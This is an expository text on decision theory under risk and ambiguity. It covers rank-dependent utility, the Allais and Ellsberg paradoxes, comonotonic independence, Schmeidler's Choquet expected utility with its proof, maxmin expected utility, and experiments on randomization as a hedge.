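Take w(0.10) = 0.186, w(0.11) = 0.195 and w(0.99) = 0.912, which lie on a curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices in 1992. Give nothing a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, and let k be the utility of $5 million. A, the sure million, is worth 1. B has a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.89 chance of $1 million, so it is worth

0.186k + (0.912 − 0.186) × 1 = 0.186k + 0.726.

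A is better than B if k is below 0.274/0.186, or about 1.47. C, the 0.11 chance of $1 million, is worth 0.195, and D, the 0.10 chance of $5 million, is worth 0.186k, so D is better than C if k is above about 1.05. Anyone whose k is between these limits makes both of Allais's choices, A over B and D over C. Under expected utility both limits are 1.1, so no value of k leads to both choices.

The range exists because the same 0.01 of probability gets a different weight in each problem. Raising the chance of at least $1 million from 0.99 to 1 adds 1 − 0.912 = 0.088 of weight, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.009.

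A value of k below 1.47 still requires a utility curve that flattens sharply. With Bernoulli's logarithm and these weights, only people whose wealth is less than about $37,000 choose A and D. In Yaari's theory k is 5, so these weights predict B and D. The theory can predict A and D with a weighting function that implies much more caution, such as w(p) = p³, but then an even chance of $100 is worth only $12.50.

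### Independence among options that rank the states alike

To see which part of independence survives, let a numbered ball decide Allais's lotteries, with prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sure-thing principle, people should ignore balls 12 to 100, because A and B pay the same on them, as do C and D. But the payoffs on these balls affect how the other balls rank. Ball 11 is the worst draw under B but better than ball 12 under C.

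Two acts are comonotonic if no state has a better outcome than another under one act and a worse outcome under the other. *The Comonotonic Sure-Thing Principle* (Chew and Wakker, 1996) restricts Savage's principle to comonotonic acts. B and C are not comonotonic, so the restricted principle does not apply to Allais's choices.

Rank-dependent utility always satisfies the restricted principle. If all the acts rank the states alike, each state has the same decision weight in every act, so a shared outcome adds the same amount to the value of each. Wakker's 1989 paper illustrates the limits of the principle with an extreme pessimist who judges a bet only by its worst payment. Two bets on a die both pay $50 on a two, and their worst payments, $20 and $10, come on a six. The pessimist prefers the first bet, and still does if both bets pay $40 on a two. If both pay $5 on a two, the pessimist finds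 them equally good, because $5 is then the worst payment in each.

Wakker (1990), in *Characterizing Optimism and Pessimism Directly through Comonotonicity*, explains the restriction by hedging. In the coin example, suppose the third ticket pays its $40 on tails instead of heads. Half of it plus half of the sure $42 is still worth $29.40. But half of it plus half of the $100 ticket pays $50 on heads and $20 on tails, which is worth 20 + 0.42 × 30 = $32.60. The third ticket pays when the $100 ticket does not, whereas a sure sum has no bad outcome to offset. Someone who dislikes uncertainty can reasonably value this hedge, but full independence for payments would rule that out. Comonotonic acts cannot hedge each other, so this reason for violating independence does not apply to them.

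Chew and Wakker prove that the restricted principle, together with the usual ordering, continuity and monotonicity conditions, gives a model more general than rank-dependent utility, in which the weight of an event can depend on the amount of money at stake. Separating u from w requires a further condition, such as consistency of the trade-offs in Wakker's method of measurement.

Wakker (1996), in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, proves that the restriction is the only difference between the two theories, since anyone who follows rank-dependent utility and satisfies the full sure-thing principle also follows expected utility. This holds for every version of rank-dependent utility that economists had derived from axioms by then, including Quiggin's and Yaari's, whether probabilities are known or unknown.

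Allais's table shows why this is true for known probabilities. Suppose we adjust the top prize until A and B are equally good. Then w(0.10) × (k − 1) equals 1 − w(0.99), the weight of ball 11 when it ranks last. By the full principle, C and D must also be equally good, so w(0.10) × (k − 1) equals w(0.11) − w(0.10), the weight of ball 11 when it ranks just below the first ten. So ball 11 must have the same weight in both places. Repeating the argument for other groups of balls makes w additive, and we have seen that an additive w leaves every probability unchanged.

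This argument needs a prize that can be adjusted freely. Wakker gives a counterexample with five states and only two outcomes, winning and losing. A person satisfies the full principle but prefers a bet that wins in state 4 to one that wins in states 1 and 3, states 2 and 3 to states 1 and 4, states 1 and 5 to states 3 and 4, and states 1, 3 and 4 to states 2 and 5. If probabilities explained these preferences, the four preferred bets would have a larger total probability of winning than the other four. But the totals are equal, because states 1, 3 and 4 appear twice on each side and states 2 and 5 appear once. The theorem therefore needs either a continuous range of outcomes or finely divisible events.

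If people break independence because of ranks, they should break it much less often when the options are comonotonic. Wakker reports that a 1994 test he ran with Ido Erev and Elke Weber did not support this prediction. The general form of rank-dependent utility described the choices no better than expected utility, and he concluded that theorists would have to specify the shape of the weights.

### Pessimism and optimism

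If w is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as the probability rises, an outcome with a given probability gets more weight the lower it ranks. With w(p) = p², the better half of an even gamble gets a weight of 0.25 and the worse half 0.75. Wakker calls this pessimism. A person can know that the coin is fair and still give more attention to the worse outcome. If w is concave, as with w(p) = √p, the better half gets about 0.71, and this is optimism. Some economists had suggested that ranks are a technical device with no intuitive content. Diecidue and Wakker (2001) answered them in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* by describing that content. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends weighting by rank as rational.

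The probability triangle shows how pessimism affects preferences between lotteries. Let w(p) = p² and let the middle outcome have a utility of ½. The value of a lottery is then half the square of its distance from the corner where the worst outcome is certain, so the indifference curves are arcs of circles around that corner. A straight line between two points on an arc runs closer to the corner than the arc does, so a mixture of two equally good lotteries is worse than either. Wakker (1994) proved that aversion to such mixtures is equivalent to a convex w. Many participants in McGranaghan and colleagues' valuation experiment liked mixtures, which does not fit a w that is convex throughout.

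In *Testing and Characterizing Properties of Nonadditive Measures*, Wakker (2001) expresses pessimism as a condition on choices that does not involve utility. Suppose a safer and a riskier act are equally good, and the safer one pays more on some event. If we change an outcome that both acts share so that this event falls in rank, a pessimist should now like the safer act at least as much as the riskier one. Allais's choices fit this condition. Moving from C and D to A and B raises the shared payment on balls 12 to 100, which puts ball 11 at the bottom, and people switch to the safe option. With enough outcomes and events, someone satisfies the condition everywhere if and only if their weights are convex. The result also covers unknown probabilities, where a capacity replaces w.

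Experimenters more often find a w that is concave for small probabilities and convex for large ones, so the best and worst outcomes both get extra weight. This would explain why the same person buys lottery tickets and insurance, without the partly convex utility curve that Friedman and Savage proposed. With linear utility and the weights from the Allais example, a person would value a 10% chance of $1,000 at $186 and pay up to $88 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000.

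Wakker considers the sudden change in weights the theory's main weakness. In the lottery with prizes of $100 and $99, each dollar added to the lower prize is worth 0.07 until that prize overtakes the other, and 0.19 after that. He calls this change ad hoc and writes that it "can never pretend to be more than an approximation". The change also breaks the smoothness that Machina's local utility functions require. Sadiraj argues in *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion* that using w to explain why people turn down small gambles may require such extreme distortions of probability that the theory then predicts an implausible aversion to other risks.

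## Ellsberg's urns and Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility

A weighting function needs probabilities to transform. The ice-cream vendor without a weather forecast has none, although Savage's theorem implies that a vendor who satisfies his axioms will choose as if they had some. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described gambles for which many reasonable people do not want to satisfy those axioms and make choices from which no probabilities can be inferred.

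### The three-colour urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion unknown to you. Someone will draw one ball. You choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
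| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Both times they chose the bet with a known number of winning balls, 30 for red and 60 for black or yellow. The bet on black could have any number of winning balls from 0 to 60, and the bet on red or yellow any number from 30 to 90.

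No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who picks the bet with the higher chance of $100 prefers red to black only if P(red) > P(black). They prefer a bet on black or yellow to one on red or yellow only if P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) gives P(black) > P(red). The shape of the utility curve doesn't matter, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. An increasing weighting function w doesn't remove the contradiction, because w(P(red)) > w(P(black)) still requires P(red) > P(black), and the other choice still requires the opposite. So someone with rank-dependent utility who forms probabilities and then weights them can make Allais's choices but not Ellsberg's.

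The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, and the other two bets both pay $100. The two choices are otherwise identical, so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow.

Another of Ellsberg's examples has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, showed that this also violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose a ball is drawn from each urn. If the colours match, it makes no difference which urn you bet on. If they differ, a bet on red from the known urn pays exactly when a bet on black from the unknown urn does. By the sure-thing principle,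 someone who prefers red from the known urn to red from the unknown one should therefore prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known one.

Ellsberg put the choices to people at seminars, without payment. He let them think, pointed out the conflict with the axioms and asked whether they stood by their answers. Samuelson did not violate the axioms. Marschak, who had published the independence axiom in 1950, violated them cheerfully, as did Dalkey. Savage, whom Ellsberg tested in 1958, also violated them and kept to his choices. These answers are weak evidence of how common the pattern is in the population, but they make it hard to dismiss as a slip. A minority preferred the bets with unknown odds in both choices, which no single probability fits either, and Ellsberg considered these preferences just as reasonable.

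Decision rules for people who know nothing about the probabilities do not explain the pattern. Choosing by the worst payoff, for instance, does not distinguish between bets that all have a worst payoff of $0 and a best payoff of $100. Ellsberg concluded that many people in such situations act conservatively. They choose as if the bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, though they do not expect the worst.

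### Horse races and roulette wheels

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler way than Savage's to derive personal probabilities from choices. Bastianello and Vergopoulos (2023), in *About Subjective Probability*, describe their idea as using known probabilities to measure unknown ones. The chances are known for a roulette wheel but not for a horse race. An Anscombe–Aumann act assigns a roulette lottery to each horse that might win. To find your probability that a horse wins, we offer you a prize if it does, and look for the chance of winning the same prize on the wheel that you find equally good. If a bet that pays $100 when the horse wins is as good to you as a 0.3 chance of $100 on the wheel, your probability that the horse wins is 0.3.

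Fishburn gave this setting its standard form in 1970. Mixing two acts f and g state by state gives the act af + (1 − a)g, which assigns the lottery af(s) + (1 − a)g(s) to state s. The half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and on yellow gives an even chance of $100 if the ball is black or yellow, and nothing if it is red.

If independence holds for all acts, the chances equivalent to bets on separate colors must add up. Suppose the bet on black is as good as a chance b of $100, the bet on yellow as good as a chance y, and the bet on black or yellow as good as a chance c. By independence, a half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and yellow is as good as the same mixture of their equivalents, which is a chance (b + y)/2 of $100. Mixing the bet on black or yellow half and half with nothing produces the same mixture, so it is also as good as a chance c/2. Therefore c = b + y. Someone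 whose equivalent chances are 1/6 for black, 1/6 for yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow violates independence.

### Mixing as a hedge

A person who prefers the half-and-half mixture to either bet may have a good reason. The bet on black might have no winning balls, and so might the bet on yellow. Mixing them removes this ambiguity, because each of the 60 black and yellow balls then gives an even chance of $100. The overall chance of winning is exactly 1/3, however many balls are black. The statistician Howard Raiffa made this point about coin tosses in 1961.

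The tickets in Wakker's coin example hedge each other in the same way, and comonotonic acts never can.

The economist David Schmeidler therefore restricted independence to comonotonic acts. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, assumed the following about preferences between Anscombe–Aumann acts:

- Weak order: preferences are complete and transitive.
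- Continuity: Jensen's condition holds for acts as well as for lotteries.
- Monotonicity: if the lottery that f gives is at least as good as the lottery that g gives in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
- Non-degeneracy: at least one act is better than another.
- Comonotonic independence: if f and h are comonotonic, and g and h are comonotonic, then f is at least as good as g exactly when af + (1 − a)h is at least as good as ag + (1 − a)h, for every a above 0 and up to 1.

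The wording of the last axiom follows Bastianello and Vergopoulos. Schmeidler also required f and g to be comonotonic with each other, but Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023), in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, point out that this requirement can be omitted. The axiom only needs to rule out cases where the added act h hedges f or g. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so it cannot hedge another act and is comonotonic with every act.

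Principi and colleagues also tried the opposite restriction, requiring independence only when h never rises from one state to another where f or g also rises, which is where hedging is strongest. This restricted axiom gave back full expected utility, although they had expected another way of deriving Schmeidler's model. The urn argument shows how that can happen, since it derived c = b + y from a mixture of two opposed bets and a mixture with a constant act, and both fall under the restriction. Anyone defending or attacking independence for acts can therefore concentrate on hedges.

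### Capacities and the Choquet integral

Without full independence, the yardstick still gives each event a number, but the numbers need not add up. They form a capacity. A capacity v on a set of states S assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every event, such that

v(∅) = 0, v(S) = 1, and v(A) ≤ v(B) whenever A is part of B.

A probability also satisfies v(A or B) = v(A) + v(B) for events that cannot both happen. For a capacity, v(A or B) may be larger or smaller than that sum.

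To average utilities over a capacity, we cannot multiply each utility by the capacity of its state, because this leads to the same violations of dominance as separate weighting did for known probabilities. Schmeidler used an integral that the French mathematician Gustave Choquet had introduced in 1953. Number the states from best to worst, so that the utilities satisfy x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ. The Choquet integral is

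x₁v({1}) + x₂[v({1, 2}) − v({1})] + … + xₙ[1 − v({1, …, n − 1})].

Each state's decision weight is the capacity v it adds to the set of better states. Choquet expected utility reduces to expected utility if v is a probability, and to rank-dependent utility if v(E) = w(P(E)) for a known probability P.

As with known probabilities, we can also collect the terms by layers of utility:

xₙ + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ)v({1, …, n − 1}) + … + (x₁ − x₂)v({1}).

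Barnett and Ding, in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, compare the Choquet integral to measuring an area with horizontal strips instead of vertical ones. Both methods give the same area with a probability, but vertical strips need a width for each state, and a capacity doesn't provide a single one.

Barnett and Ding apply the integral to the three-colour urn with the following capacity: 1/3 for red, 1/6 for black, 1/6 for yellow, 2/3 for black or yellow, and 1/2 for red together with either of the other colours. Give $100 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. The Choquet integral of a bet is then the capacity of the event on which it pays:

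| Bet | Value | Certainty equivalent if utility is linear in money |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | 1/6 | $16.67 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 | $50.00 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Red is better than black, and black or yellow is better than red or yellow, as in Ellsberg's choices.

For example, suppose an act has utility 0.9 on black, 0.5 on red and 0.1 on yellow. Black ranks first and gets a weight of 1/6. Red gets 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, and yellow gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The act is worth 0.15 + 0.167 + 0.05, or about 0.37. Adding up layers gives the same total: 0.1 on every color, plus 0.4 × 1/2 for the layer that red and black reach, plus 0.4 × 1/6 for the layer that only black reaches.

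In every ranking of the three colours, red gets a weight of 1/3. Of the other two colours, the one with the better outcome gets 1/6 and the one with the worse outcome gets 1/2. This person therefore chooses as if 15 of the 60 unknown balls were the colour with the better outcome and 45 were the other. If the better outcome moves from black to yellow, they choose as if the 15 balls were yellow instead of black. No fixed belief about the urn can produce this behaviour, but it closely matches Ellsberg's description of people who act conservatively.

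The half-and-half mixture of the bets on black and on yellow has a utility of ½ on both colours and 0 on red. Its value is ½ × v(black or yellow) = ½ × 2/3 = 1/3. This is twice the 1/6 each bet is worth alone, and equal to the value of the bet on red, which also wins with a known chance of 1/3. The bet on black and the bet on black or yellow are comonotonic, because they never rank two colours in opposite orders. Their half-and-half mixture has a utility of 1 on black, ½ on yellow and 0 on red. Its value is ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 2/3 = 5/12, the average of the two bets' values, as comonotonic independence requires.

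Ellsberg's choices require only that v(red) is higher than v(black), and that v(black or yellow) is higher than v(red or yellow), so other numbers would fit them too. The model also fits the minority who like unknown odds. If the capacities of black and of yellow are raised to 1/2, and those of red with either other colour to 5/6, the bet on black beats the bet on red, and the bet on red or yellow beats the bet on black or yellow. The half-and-half mixture of black and yellow, still worth 1/3, is then worse than either bet alone. Schmeidler defined ambiguity aversion as a liking for such mixtures, which corresponds to a condition on capacities called convexity. A capacity on three colours has six free numbers, so it can fit either pattern, and testing the model requires more choices than Ellsberg's four bets provide.

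### Schmeidler's theorem and its proof

Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when the person ranks acts f by the Choquet integral of u(f(s)) with respect to v, for some capacity v and some utility function u that is linear on lotteries. The capacity is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

The proof starts with the constant acts. They are all comonotonic with one another, so for them the restricted axiom is full independence. Together with weak order and continuity, it gives a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u for lotteries, by the earlier proof. This u is not constant, because if all lotteries were equally good, monotonicity would make all acts equally good, which non-degeneracy excludes. We can set the scale so that u is 0 for some lottery and 1 for a better one.

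Any act f now has a utility profile x, which lists u(f(s)) for every state s. Two acts with the same profile give equally good lotteries in each state, so by monotonicity they are equally good. The person's ranking of acts therefore depends only on their profiles. With finitely many states, f ranks between the best and the worst of the lotteries it can give. By continuity, some mixture of these two lotteries is exactly as good as f, and we define I(x) as the utility of that mixture. I ranks profiles in the same order as the person ranks the acts that have them. It never falls when a profile rises in some states and falls in none, and if x has the same utility c in every state, then I(x) = c.

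This step assumes that a lottery has the same utility in every state. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) points out that if an umbrella is worth more in the rain, for example, each state needs its own utility scale. We then can't say whether an act is better in one state than in another until we fix how the scales compare, so comonotonicity isn't well defined either.

The next step uses comonotonic independence. Let f and g be comonotonic acts with profiles x and y. Let P be a lottery as good as f, and Q a lottery as good as g. In the mixture af + (1 − a)g we can replace f with P, because g is comonotonic with both f and P. We can then replace g with Q, because P is a constant act. Neither replacement makes the mixture better or worse, so

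I(ax + (1 − a)y) = aI(x) + (1 − a)I(y).

If y is zero in every state, this becomes I(ax) = aI(x), so scaling a profile scales its value by the same factor. Taking a = ½ and doubling both sides then gives

I(x + y) = I(x) + I(y) for comonotonic x and y.

(If x + y falls outside the range of available utilities, we shrink the profiles first and scale the result back up.) The equation can fail for profiles that are not comonotonic. The bets on black and on yellow are worth 1/6 each, but their profiles sum to the profile of the bet on black or yellow, which is worth 2/3.

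The last step is a theorem that Schmeidler had published in 1986. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) gives it in a compact form: a rule that assigns numbers to profiles is a Choquet integral for some capacity if and only if it is monotone, adds up over comonotonic profiles and assigns 1 to the profile that is 1 everywhere. When there are finitely many states, the proof is short. Let v(E) be the value of the profile that is 1 on the event E and 0 elsewhere. Then v(∅) = 0, v(S) = 1, and v never falls as events grow, so v is a capacity. Now number the states from best to worst and build any profile x out of layers. Start with xₙ in every state. Add xₙ₋₁ − xₙ in every state except the worst, then xₙ₋₂ − xₙ₋₁ in every state except the worst two, and so on. No layer is higher in a worse state than in a better one, so all the layers are comonotonic and their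 values add up:

I(x) = xₙ + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ)v({1, …, n − 1}) + … + (x₁ − x₂)v({1}).

This is the Choquet integral. The capacity is unique because v(E) must equal the value of a bet on E, which the yardstick measures.

Conversely, anyone who ranks acts by a Choquet integral satisfies comonotonic independence. As with rank-dependent utility and the comonotonic sure-thing principle, this is because each state has the same decision weight in two comonotonic acts and in their mixtures.

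### Whether the coin or the ball comes first

The value of the hedge depends on whether the ball is drawn before the wheel is spun. In an Anscombe–Aumann act, the ball determines which lottery you get, and the wheel then determines the prize. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, ask what happens if the wheel is spun first.

Their example uses a fair coin and an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportion. One bet pays $10 if the coin lands heads. Another pays $10 if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. Suppose you see the ball before the coin. Whatever its colour, the second bet then gives you an even chance of $10, as the bet on heads does. The Anscombe–Aumann setting represents the two bets by the same act, so it doesn't allow a preference between them. But if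 you see the coin first, the second bet becomes a bet on red after heads and on black after tails. Both are ambiguous, so someone who dislikes ambiguity could reasonably prefer the plain bet on heads.

Monet and Vergopoulos derive a model for this order, in which a person first takes the Choquet integral for each result of the coin and then averages these values. If a coin decides whether you hold the bet on black or the bet on yellow in the three-colour urn, the gamble is worth ½ × 1/6 + ½ × 1/6 = 1/6 in their model, compared with 1/3 in Schmeidler's. The order makes no difference for someone who satisfies full expected utility.

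They consider both orders plausible, and many experiments do not tell participants which one applies. This matters because experimenters often let a participant make several choices and then pay out one of them at random. In Schmeidler's model, a participant could use that random selection to hedge across the bets, and so choose ambiguous bets they would refuse if they had only one choice to make. The problem does not arise for someone who treats the selection as happening before the ball is drawn.

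### Deriving the integral without lotteries

The lotteries make Schmeidler's proof short, but they also limit the theorem. It covers only people who satisfy independence for known probabilities, so it can't describe someone who makes Allais's choices between lotteries with stated odds. It also assumes that some probabilities are objective. Gilboa and Wakker independently removed the lotteries, in different ways.

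Gilboa went back to Savage's setting, where acts assign plain outcomes to states, and replaced the sure-thing principle with an axiom about improving acts. Suppose two acts are equally good, and raising the outcome from x to y on event A in the first does at least as much good as raising it from x to y on event B in the second. The axiom then requires A to count for at least as much as B in every other comparison of this kind, as long as the acts involving A are comonotonic with one another and so are the acts involving B. Without the comonotonicity condition, the axiom is equivalent to Savage's own conditions for acts with finitely many outcomes.

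Ellsberg's choices show why the proviso is needed. People would rather raise red from $0 to $100 than raise black when yellow pays nothing, but they would rather raise black when yellow pays $100. Red ranks above yellow after the raise in the first case but below yellow before the raise in the second, so the acts involved are not comonotonic, and the axiom allows the reversal.

Dropping additivity requires stronger assumptions elsewhere. Savage needed only two outcomes to determine a person's probabilities, whereas Gilboa needed three. With two outcomes, every act is a bet, and choices between bets determine only how events rank by capacity. Squaring every capacity would leave that ranking unchanged. Squaring an additive probability is ruled out because the result would not be additive. In Schmeidler's setting, lotteries between two prizes provide the intermediate outcomes. Gilboa's theorem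 also requires events that one can divide as finely as one likes, so it does not apply to a three-colour urn on its own. Gilboa's proof could use almost none of Savage's results and could not use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

Wakker (1989), in *Continuous Subjective Expected Utility with Non-Additive Probabilities*, allowed finitely many states, such as three colours, but required a rich set of outcomes, such as all amounts of money. He thought that lotteries with known probabilities would seem artificial in many economic applications. His main axiom extends the trade-off method that compared the step from $100 to $130 with the step from $130 to $165. Suppose a person's choices that vary the outcome in one state reveal that the step from β to α is no larger in utility than the step from δ to γ. If the person prefers an act with α in some other state to an act with β there, they must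 still prefer the first act when γ replaces α and δ replaces β. The axiom applies only within groups of acts that rank the states in the same order.

The proof is much longer than Schmeidler's because there are no lotteries to provide a utility scale. Wakker takes the rankings of the states one at a time (three colours have six). For acts that share a ranking, a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu gives a value that is a sum with one term for each state. The trade-off axiom then implies that each term is the same utility function times a decision weight. The weights for different rankings come from one capacity only if the total weight of the best states depends on which states they are and not on their order. In the urn, when black and yellow both rank above red, their weights sum to 2/3, whether black gets 1/6 and yellow 1/2 or the other way round. Wakker admits that his axiom is less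 simple and appealing than comonotonic independence.

*A Simple Axiomatization of Nonadditive Expected Utility* (Sarin and Wakker, 1992) keeps the roulette wheel but makes its result part of the state. Some events, such as the wheel's numbers, are unambiguous and have ordinary probabilities, while others, such as the colour of the ball, may have capacities that are not additive. The main axiom, cumulative dominance, adapts stochastic dominance to acts. If, for every outcome level, a person finds a bet that f reaches that level at least as good as a bet that g does, then the person finds f at least as good as g.

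The Choquet integral follows quickly from cumulative dominance. Suppose an act on the urn has utility 0.9 on black, 0.5 on red and 0.1 on yellow. A bet on black is as good as a bet on one-sixth of the wheel, and a bet on black or red is as good as a bet on half of it. A second act depends only on the wheel, with utility 0.9 on the first sixth, 0.5 on the next third and 0.1 on the remaining half. For each utility level, a bet that the first act reaches it is as good as a bet that the second act does, so by cumulative dominance the two acts are equally good. The expected utility of the second act is about 0.37, which is also the Choquet integral of the first.

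This approach does not force a person to value the hedge at 1/3. If a coin replaces the wheel, a person may give the event "heads and black, or tails and yellow" its own capacity, as with any other event. Monet and Vergopoulos show that their model, in which the coin is tossed before the ball is drawn, is a special case of Sarin and Wakker's.

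## Ambiguity aversion, sets of priors and tests of the Choquet model

Under the urn's capacity, the bets on black and on yellow are worth 1/6 each, and a half-and-half mixture of them is worth 1/3. For Schmeidler, a person is ambiguity averse, or in his term uncertainty averse, if they find every mixture of two equally good acts at least as good as either. He proved that people who follow his model are ambiguity averse exactly when their capacity is convex, which means that for all events A and B

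v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≥ v(A) + v(B).

If A and B cannot both happen, v(A and B) is 0, so the capacity of "A or B" is at least the sum of their capacities. In the urn, "black or yellow" has capacity 2/3, which is more than the sum for black and yellow, 1/6 + 1/6.

Mixing a bet on A half and half with a bet on B shows why a liking for mixtures requires convexity. The mixture has utility 1 if both events happen, ½ if only one does and 0 if neither does, so its Choquet integral is ½v(A or B) + ½v(A and B). If the two bets are equally good, the mixture must be worth at least ½v(A) + ½v(B), which is the inequality above. If the bet on B is worse, we can add a constant to its utility in every state until the two are equally good. This adds half the constant to both sides, so the same inequality follows.

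### The core

The core of a capacity is the set of all probabilities that give every event a probability at least as large as its capacity. For the urn, red must have probability at least 1/3 and black or yellow at least 2/3, so red has exactly 1/3. Black and yellow must each have at least 1/6, and since their probabilities sum to 2/3, neither can have more than 1/2. The core therefore contains every probability that gives red 1/3 and black between 1/6 and 1/2, as if the urn held between 15 and 45 black balls.

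If black has probability p, the act with utility 0.9 on black, 0.5 on red and 0.1 on yellow has expected utility 0.9p + 0.5/3 + 0.1(2/3 − p), or about 0.23 + 0.8p. Over the core this runs from 0.37 to 0.63, and the lowest value, 0.37, is the act's Choquet integral. Every act on this urn has a Choquet integral equal to its lowest expected utility over the core, because expected utility is lowest when whichever of black and yellow has the better outcome has probability 1/6 and the other has 1/2, and these are the Choquet decision weights.

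With finitely many states, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over the core for every convex capacity. When the states are ranked from best to worst, the decision weight of a state is the capacity it adds to the set of better states. Convexity means that a state adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. If the states of any event E are added one by one in this order, each adds at most its decision weight, so their weights total at least v(E). The decision weights are therefore a probability in the core, and the Choquet integral is the expected utility under that probability. Every other probability in the core gives each set of best states at least its capacity, which is the total of those states' decision weights. It therefore gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of utility, and its expected utility is no lower.

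This also shows that people with a convex capacity like mixtures. A mixture's lowest expected utility is at least the average of the two acts' lowest expected utilities, because the probability that is worst for one act may not be worst for the other.

### Sets of priors

A prior is the probability a person assigns to events before getting further evidence. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that someone facing Ellsberg's unknown urn has too little information to settle on one prior, and so considers a set of them and values each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility.

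Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility model adds ambiguity aversion to Schmeidler's axioms and replaces comonotonic independence with certainty independence. Certainty independence requires that mixing two acts with the same constant act preserves the preference between them. It is weaker than comonotonic independence because a constant act is comonotonic with every act. Gilboa and Schmeidler also find it more appealing, since people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary act.

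The proof starts, like Schmeidler's, by giving each utility profile x a value I(x). Certainty independence implies that scaling a profile scales its value, and that adding a constant to a profile adds the same constant to its value. Ambiguity aversion implies that I(x + y) is at least I(x) + I(y). By a theorem about separating convex sets, each profile x has a probability under which the average of x is I(x) and the average of every other profile y is at least I(y). The set of priors consists of these probabilities and their mixtures and limits, and I(x) is the lowest average of x over the set. If at least one act is better than another, the set is unique.

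The set can describe a state of mind, or it can list the distributions that a statistician regards as possible. In the second case, the theorem supports Abraham Wald's 1950 recommendation to choose by the worst case when no prior is available.

The Choquet model with a convex capacity agrees with the maxmin model whose set of priors is the capacity's core. Otherwise the two can differ. A capacity can represent someone who likes ambiguity, which maxmin excludes, and maxmin allows sets that are not the core of any capacity. Suppose a ball comes from one of two urns, and you do not know which. Urn I holds 5 red, 3 black and 2 yellow balls, and urn II holds 2 red, 4 black and 4 yellow. If the set of priors contains these two possibilities and their mixtures, a bet on black has a maxmin value of 0.3, its chance in urn I, and a bet on red or black has a value of 0.6, its chance in urn II. A half-and-half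 mixture of the two bets wins with a chance of 0.55 in urn I and 0.5 in urn II, so its value is 0.5.

The two bets are comonotonic, so a Choquet integral that matches the values of the individual bets would value their mixture at the average, 0.45. This is the mixture's chance of winning if the urn holds 3 red, 3 black and 4 yellow balls. That urn is in the core but is not one of the possible urns. Although comonotonic acts cannot hedge each other across colours, mixing these two bets hedges against uncertainty about which urn is used.

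### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa used mixing to argue against ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's two-urn example, you can toss a fair coin and bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Your chance of winning is then even, as with the known urn, so you have no reason to pay extra for it.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, gives three replies. First, if the coin lands first, you still hold an ambiguous bet, a point Monet and Vergopoulos also make. Second, Ellsberg never let people choose both the colour and the urn, as he noted in a footnote, so they could not use a coin to choose the colour. Third, someone who slightly prefers red may not go through with a bet on black if the coin selects it.

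In Saito's model, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly a person believes that tossing the coin removes ambiguity. If each bet on the unknown urn is worth 0.4 and a bet on the known urn is worth 0.5, the coin toss is worth 0.5δ + 0.4(1 − δ). Someone with δ = 1 pays nothing extra for the known urn when free to pick the colour, but still pays extra when the experimenter fixes the colour.

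*Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) tested whether people use randomization to hedge against ambiguity. A known bag held one red and one blue chip, and an unknown bag held two chips that could each be either colour. A correct bet paid €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one. In the control group, 84 people picked a colour and then a bag, and about half gave up the extra 20 cents for the known bag. Another 350 people chose a bag for each colour, and a die roll determined which choice counted. Only 25–29% of them took the known bag for both colours.

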